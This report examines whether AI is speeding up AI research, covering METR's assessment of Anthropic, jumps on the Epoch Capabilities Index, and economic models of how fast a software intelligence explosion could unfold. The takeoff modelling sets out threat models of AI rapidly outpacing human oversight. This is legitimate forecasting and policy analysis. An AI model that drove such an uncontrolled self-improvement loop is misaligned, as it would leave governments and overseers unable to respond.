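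Chan and colleagues foresee other difficulties with trials. The results depend on the participants' expertise and the tasks the organisers choose, and trials from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ. Good participants are also expensive. Even a perfect trial would measure uplift, but not how much that uplift improves models.

### Following the money

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to computing. As AI takes over work, companies need to buy more computing per researcher. A laboratory that spends $100 million on staff and $300 million on computing has a share of 75 percent. If it triples its spending on computing and spends the same amount on staff, the share rises to 90 percent.

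The share would rise just as much if the company spent the money on a larger training run designed without AI, or if chips became more expensive. Knowing how the computing is divided up helps, because a laboratory that automates its research should be devoting more of it to running models for its own staff.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers' use of AI has become a serious expense. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median figure comes to $600,000 a year, comparable to a well-paid researcher's salary, although OpenAI's actual costs are presumably below list prices. These sums indicate how heavily the company relies on its agents but don't measure how much it benefits from them.

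One advantage of spending as a signpost is that it depends less on how productive people feel. Chan and colleagues name the share of spending and the division of computing as good candidates for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The rate at which models improve is the most direct measure of acceleration. METR used this measure in its November assessment, with far better access to a company's data than outsiders normally get.

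METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

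The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A guide to the index, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This lets analysts compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to earlier scores and another to later ones, then divide the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

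METR found that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR's overall estimate was also a roughly twofold acceleration, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. That estimate drew on all the other evidence METR saw as well, and it used March 2024 to October 2025 as the reference period.

The index figure depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the pooled figure a poor guide to Anthropic.

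METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now moves at 2 times its old pace, it would move at about 1.2 times that pace without the recent growth in AI's help. The old pace already included some help from AI, so this doesn't compare Anthropic with a laboratory that uses no AI.

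METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

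METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities midway through the process, before METR had reached a conclusion. It said that one member of its team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

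### How far to trust the twofold estimate

The claim that AI caused the gain is the weakest part. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR had no decisive evidence for it. Ruling out faster growth in training compute still leaves better training data, new methods that people thought of, and luck as possible explanations. AI may have helped with the first two, but the surveys do badly on questions like how much it contributed compared with the researchers.

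Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's index could likewise show a real doubling on well-specified tasks while the judgement needed to run a research programme improved at its old rate. The best models also get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes their scores harder to tell apart.

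Outsiders with only public models would have seen less. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but acknowledges that the public data could be read as a single step up at Mythos with no other change of pace. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had concluded that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a lot.

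Some things count in METR's favour. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate in August was a speed-up of just below two times, although the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR's and Anthropic's estimates draw on much of the same internal data, so they aren't independent, but two groups with different interests interpreted those data similarly.

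Some acceleration at Anthropic therefore looks likely, and AI probably caused a good part of it. The factor of 2 is much less certain, so a government that would act differently at 1.4 than at 2 can't yet tell which is closer to the truth.

### Looking for results in public

If AI is making research much faster, discoveries should be arriving faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, used public records in August to check whether they were, treating January 2026 as the likely turning point.

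The clearest change was in software security. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of those. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 to 36 by late June. Many of the new cURL flaws were minor, and attackers' use of known flaws grew much more slowly than the number of flaws.

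Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though the evidence was hard to interpret. Cunningham and Rush checked several well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial equations, which a counterexample disproved. They considered these solutions only weak evidence of acceleration.

The records closest to AI research showed no such change. Cunningham and Rush collected seven long-running series on the efficiency of algorithms, and none had a clear break. One was the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. Another was Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that has gained about 50 points a year on the chess rating scale since 2013. AI had contributed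 one small patch to make it faster. METR called the result "somewhat of a puzzle", because researchers had reported that even cheap, simple systems could beat the best known solutions to optimisation problems.

Part of the explanation may be that a large gain on one component produces a much smaller gain in the whole system. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had made one important piece of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

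Secrecy may explain more. A company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason to keep it secret, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public Fable 5 model will help with building frontier language models. The pace of progress in the public contests could stay flat while the same kind of work sped up inside the companies.

One of Chan and colleagues' metrics, the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, would help to settle this. If that requirement fell by half each year before a company adopted AI agents and now falls by three-quarters each year, the company's methods are improving twice as fast, whatever its staff believe about their productivity. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

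## Telling a sudden capability jump from noise

A government may first notice faster AI progress when one new model does far better than the trend predicted. The jump was a one-time step if later models improve at the old rate from the new, higher level, but the slope of the trend has changed if they keep improving faster than before.

Suppose AI will become dangerous in some way when the best model scores 28 points higher on a capabilities index than it does today. If the top score rises by 14 points a year, the government has two years. A one-time jump of five points would bring the danger forward by about four months, while a doubling of the yearly gain would bring it forward by a year. If the danger were 56 points away, the jump would still bring it forward by only about four months, but the doubling would bring it forward by two years.

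### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known public scale for spotting jumps is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Besides each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D, the calculation estimates a slope α that describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI relates them with this formula:

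expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model at 140 on the index should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

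The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force the records to rise in a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, also reports that capability scores account for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

How much improvement a point represents still depends on modelling choices. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. If a point near 170 represents less real improvement than a point near 150, steady progress will look like acceleration on the index.

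Scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Today's best models are far above 150, and few benchmarks are hard enough to place them precisely. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November Epoch AI had it at 169. At 14 points a year, that revision equals about two and a half months of progress.

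### Five points in ten weeks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, five points is a little over four months of progress.

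The two releases were about ten weeks apart, and in that time the record rose almost twice as fast as the trend. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) dates Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September, and The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of four models released within the same 72 hours.

The gap between the models is probably real. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had put at 166, about three points lower. Five points is a larger gap than that. But the rate of progress depends heavily on which earlier model is the starting point:

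| Starting point | Score | Rise to 174 | Time taken | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 24 | 15 months | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 11.5 | 5 months | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 5 | 10 weeks | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 8 | 10 weeks | 42 |

Whether a gain looks like a sudden jump also depends on when companies release their models. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.2 until mid-January, and no other model had set a new record in the meantime, the same five-point gain would have been on trend.

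Epoch AI's analysis of data up to August found no general speed-up in the index, which had followed a straight line. By mid-August the trend had reached 164.5, while the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had scored in June. The same line extended to 9 November reaches about 168, and Fable 5.2 was six points above it by then.

All 13 record-setting models behind the trend were within about two points of the line, so a six-point gap looks like more than ordinary scatter. But Epoch AI calculated a 90 percent range for the next record, which allows for errors in the scores and in the slope. The range for 9 November was about 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the edge. Revisions like Astra's may also explain a few of the six points. Bogaart and colleagues noted that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but called the score "just one data point". The August and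 November results are compatible, since one describes two years of records and the other a few months.

### Four ways to land above the line

The most ordinary cause of a sudden jump is a larger training run. A company that trains one model with several times the usual computing power gets some of its future progress early. Unless it can keep increasing computing power at the new rate, progress will return to its old rate with later models. The larger model should also be more expensive to run.

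Tuning to benchmarks is harder to spot. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, than their general capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which includes images. They took this as weak evidence that companies train for different strengths. A model tuned this way can set a record without being much more useful for other work. In Hong's test, the two models at the top of the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were among the six that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

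A new method can cause a sudden jump in capability, a change in the rate of progress, or both. The first reasoning model on Epoch AI's trend line, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6, about four points above the trend for models without reasoning. Progress then sped up from 6 points a year to 14. Yet o1-mini's score doesn't look like an outlier even in hindsight, because Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the older trend extended to almost 138.

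Automated research should make AI capabilities improve faster, because each better model helps build the next. But the first model it produces may look no different from one from an unusually large training run.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* based its title on Anthropic's own version of the index. The essay put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, using scores read off Anthropic's chart. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, eight points is about six months of progress. Todd also estimated six months.

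The larger figure comes from fitting a line with a bend in it. If the bend is at Opus 4.6, the slope rises 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, so two months at the new pace equals 8.6 months at the old one. If the bend is at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises only 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8. With the bend at Opus 4.6, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, so any luck or error in that score directly affects the result. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that other reasonable selections of benchmarks could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

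On Epoch AI's scale, there was hardly a jump. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's figures and put Mythos Preview at about 161 there too, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. The public trend in early April was 159.5. Opus 4.6 had been two points below that trend, so Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI.

Training compute is a plausible explanation for the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training had taken about 10²⁷ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this roughly matches the industry's long-run trend, though it may have been above Anthropic's own. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, returned to Anthropic's earlier capability trend. This fits the compute explanation if Opus 4.7 was a smaller model, but Opus 4.7 also came too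 soon to have gained much from Mythos Preview's help.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said the models they had at the time hadn't helped significantly, but it couldn't publish the details. Todd also calculates that if AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, far too little to produce six months of progress in two months.

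*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Starting from 161 on Anthropic's index in April, the old slope would give a score of about 170 by 9 November, the 1.86-fold slope 178, and the 4.28-fold slope 201. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. The April figure was read off a chart, and Anthropic may have revised its index since. Still, Mythos Preview now looks more like an early point on a slope about twice as steep as the old one than an isolated step. METR also estimates a roughly twofold acceleration, but its estimate relies partly on the same index.

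Capabilities could also jump and then keep improving at a faster rate than before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well.

Officials had more concrete reasons to pay attention. Mythos Preview could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in software thought to be highly secure, and Anthropic withheld it from general release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. By June, Anthropic reportedly had about six engineers at the National Security Agency working on offensive cyber operations, and the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to two newer models. An official who watched only the public index would have seen a model a point or two above trend. An average over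 dozens of benchmarks can stay near its trend line while one dangerous ability improves enormously, and that ability is equally dangerous whether the average has jumped or its slope has changed.

### What release dates hide

The jump barely appeared in the public record because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The first public Fable came out on 9 June and scored half a point above Epoch AI's trend. The trend had risen by more than two points in the two months since April, so most of the jump no longer showed above it.

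The public record still lags behind internal models. In early December, Lifland noted that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model that scored 186.3 on its own index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. At a rate of 29 points a year, that lead equals nearly three months of progress.

Release schedules can also create false patterns. A company that improves steadily by 14 points a year but releases a model only every six months will appear to jump seven points each time. Another company might make one large advance and release it as three models of increasing size over half a year, which outsiders would see as a steeper trend.

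The record can start rising faster even if no company speeds up. Suppose one company leads by five points and improves by 14 points a year, while its rival improves by 20. The rival takes the lead after ten months, and the record then rises by 20 points a year instead of 14.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that something similar had confused the debate. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the record is not rising at four times its original pace. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may simply have come from the training method behind reasoning models, which reached Anthropic a year later. If so, coding agents would deserve less credit than METR gives them.

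Delays inside a company can also produce a jump. METR rearranged OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text and found a sudden improvement around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years. Fixing this would have let OpenAI benefit from two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power that had been waiting for the fix. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the default explanation unless another fits better.

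### How many more models it takes

The time needed to tell a step from a new slope depends on how far scores scatter around their line. If s is the typical distance from the line and tᵢ are the release dates, the standard error of a fitted slope is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. Epoch AI's 13 record-setting models scatter by about 1.2 points and arrived about seven and a half weeks apart. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the difference between the slopes has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

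On those figures, telling a slope of 28 points a year from one of 14 takes the model that jumped and three later record-setting models, or about five months. If the new slope is only 1.4 times the old one, it takes five later models and almost nine months. If the scatter is 2 points instead of 1.2, the two cases take four and eight later models. Todd suggested watching the next one or two big releases, which would be enough to detect only a very large change. For Fable 5.2, even a doubling of the slope would not be clear until about April 2027.

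Even with access to unreleased models and a new internal score every two weeks, detecting a doubling in the rate of progress would still take about 14 weeks, because the scores would diverge only gradually from the old trend.

Ho and colleagues tried a faster method on simulated data. It finds the bend that best fits the scores and raises an alarm if the slope has at least doubled. When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, it detected a real doubling within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54 percent under some conditions. At the 38 percent rate, if one period in five contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, only about 40 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

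On real data, the method showed a 1.95-fold speedup in progress in April 2024. That was just under the twofold threshold, so the method would not have raised an alarm.

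## Estimating how fast takeoff could follow

A government convinced that AI was speeding up AI research would next want to know how long it had before AI far surpassed human researchers. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so estimates of its length come from economic models of research, fitted to the history of software and a few figures from AI companies. These estimates range from months to more than a decade, largely because they depend on one ratio that is hard to measure.

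### A model of the feedback loop

The standard model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives growth. It tracks the efficiency of AI software, A, which doubles when a company can get the same performance from half the computing power:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research input, the amount of work that goes into improving the software, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. λ describes how much the pace rises when more research happens at once. If λ is 1, twice as much research doubles the pace, but λ is usually lower because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β describes how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the pace unless R also rises. (This β has nothing to do with the one in METR's time-horizon curve.)

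R depends on hiring when people do the research, but once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. This is because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1.

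Past data can help estimate r, because r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done on it doubles, whether people or machines do that research.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 0.5, the company's computing power is fixed and the first doubling takes three months. The table gives the later doublings in months:

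| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together | First twenty together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 42 | 125 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 22 | 34 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 10 | 10 |

Ten doublings would also take thirty months with no feedback from AI, provided the company hired enough people to keep the pace steady. If research input stopped growing altogether, they would take about 225 months, or almost 19 years.

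Small differences in estimates of r change the warning time so much because their effect compounds with every doubling. Each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last at r = 0.8 and 7 percent less time at r = 1.2. Early on, the second doubling would arrive less than two weeks sooner in the faster case, which is well within the noise of any existing measurement. The first three doublings would take eight to ten months, and the remaining seven would take another 14 months at r = 1.2 or 32 months at r = 0.8.

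The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took six weeks instead of three months, every total in the table would halve. The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1. At r = 2 it implies infinitely many doublings in a little over ten months, so a realistic forecast has to include some limit on how good software can become.

### Estimating r from the history of software

The Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collected estimates of r for several kinds of software. The most relevant came from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, where r was about 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research input by counting people who published in the field, which ignores any change in how good they were. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming,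 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Efficiency leaves out much of what makes new models better, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stops growing, because some past software progress probably depended on having more chips for experiments. That range includes both a takeoff that accelerates and one that slows down.

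Software could still improve quickly in a fizzle. In one of their examples, full automation cuts the first doubling to a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from more chips, but this improvement would start from systems that could already do all the work of AI researchers. If r were 3 instead, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

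Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how far such a process would go. They imagine an AI system that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. To get r for that situation, they started from the computer-vision figure and adjusted it five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
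|---|---|
| None (training efficiency in computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models improve after their main training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median just above 1. The upward and downward corrections nearly cancel, and several are little more than informed guesses, so the median is weak evidence that r exceeds 1.

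At the model's central values, though, r speeds up progress less than the initial jump from automation does. Labour makes up half of research input and computing for experiments the other half, which halves the effect of extra labour. In the formula r = λα/β, labour's share α is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. Each doubling then takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. But full automation makes software progress eight times as fast from the start, with a range of 2 to 32. By the model's broad measure, software has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days.

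They assume that software and additional computing each supplied half of recent AI progress. If software progress stays at eight times its usual pace for a year, with no new chips, that year would therefore bring four ordinary years of AI progress. This helps explain why they see about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, even though r is close to 1, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. Three years of progress is roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to o3.

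The eightfold figure is also uncertain. In one survey, five AI researchers gave estimates equivalent to about a tenfold speed-up in software progress when asked directly, and 28-fold when asked to add up the sources of the speed-up. A simple economic calculation gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower number partly because weaker AI might find many of the easy improvements first. If AI is already causing most of Anthropic's acceleration, as METR thinks, some of that speed-up may be happening now, before full automation.

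In their model, r also falls steadily as software approaches its limit, which they place 6 to 16 years of ordinary progress beyond the first fully automated system. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress begins to slow. They call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Whether experiments hold research back

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. If careful thought can replace many experiments, a company with far more AI labour could make rapid progress with the chips it already has. If every good idea needs its own large experiment, most of the extra labour would sit idle until chips became available.

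Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing matter equally at first, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing stays fixed. Research input would rise 35-fold if σ were 2.58 and tenfold if σ were 1. If σ were 0.5, it would almost double, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

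In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this they got a value of 2.58, which would make a software-driven intelligence explosion possible.

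Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing. The best models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments, and they find that growth would explode only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find over time. They consider that implausible.

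The data are too limited to show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and estimated some of the wages from job postings and similar sources. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

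The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Their 60 percent figure would fall considerably if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate were correct.

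Training time is another possible bottleneck, since the best models can take months to train. But training runs could get shorter as software improves. If the first run after automation takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. At 75 percent, they will fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that retraining would make the path to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. Retraining would then delay a takeoff without preventing it, which would give governments more time to respond.

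### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026, revised September) whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour and computing stopped growing. They call such acceleration self-sustaining. It can happen before AI does all the research, and it can later stop. An explosion to infinity is a much stronger condition.

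Their test multiplies three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, giving a return of 1.
2. The extra research effort that comes from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The points gained on the index when software efficiency improves, which they put at about 4.5 for each doubling.

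If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. With a return of 1, doubling efficiency must double research effort, so each point must add at least 15 percent.

A rough estimate of what each point adds comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The estimate assumes that uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about half, too little to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The true figure could be lower, because the staff probably overestimated their gain and because research also needs computing power.

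The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. The tripling of efficiency comes only from research on the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold yearly growth for all software progress, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent and mean the loop is already self-sustaining. On the other hand, research effort has probably grown faster too since coding agents arrived. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to add more than it used to, since early language models contributed almost nothing to research.

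An acceleration could look like a takeoff for the first few months and then stop, for reasons that would be hard to see at the time. AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve slows it down.

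Better methods may also need more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If automated researchers invent methods that work only in training runs too large for the company's existing chips, capability will stall until the company gets more.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could quickly become extremely good at programming and mathematics while making ordinary progress at work whose results are hard to check. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

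Better AI also creates a second loop by bringing in more revenue and investment, which buy more chips and data. This loop could sustain an acceleration, though probably a slower one, even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. Outsiders also have more ways to interrupt it. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

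### From twofold acceleration to tenfold uplift

The most alarming reading of current evidence came the day after METR published its November assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. The argument has four steps:

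1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.
2. Capability depends on training computing as well as software, and faster growth in computing didn't cause the change. Software must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the starting figure is uncertain.
3. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased 4 to 9 times.
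4. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the uplift might be about tenfold.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Such an uplift is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people get less than ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one person.

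The second step is sound if software and computing contribute separately to progress. If each had supplied half of past progress and computing continued at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If software had supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. METR's range for the acceleration was a factor of 1.3 to 3. If software and computing have equal shares, a factor of 1.3 implies a labour uplift of about 2.6, and a factor of 3 implies 25, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. METR also attributed only about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would put the uplift at a little under 6.

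The square-root rule in the third step is also an assumption. For software progress to be 2.5 times as fast as before, the uplift must be about 6 if labour makes up half of research input, 4 if it makes up two thirds and 16 if it makes up one third. If labour and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, no uplift would be large enough. An AI-driven doubling of the pace would therefore be evidence against a severe shortage of experiments, at least so far. Mowshowitz similarly reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a bottleneck might not be visible until research reached it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would help outsiders judge.

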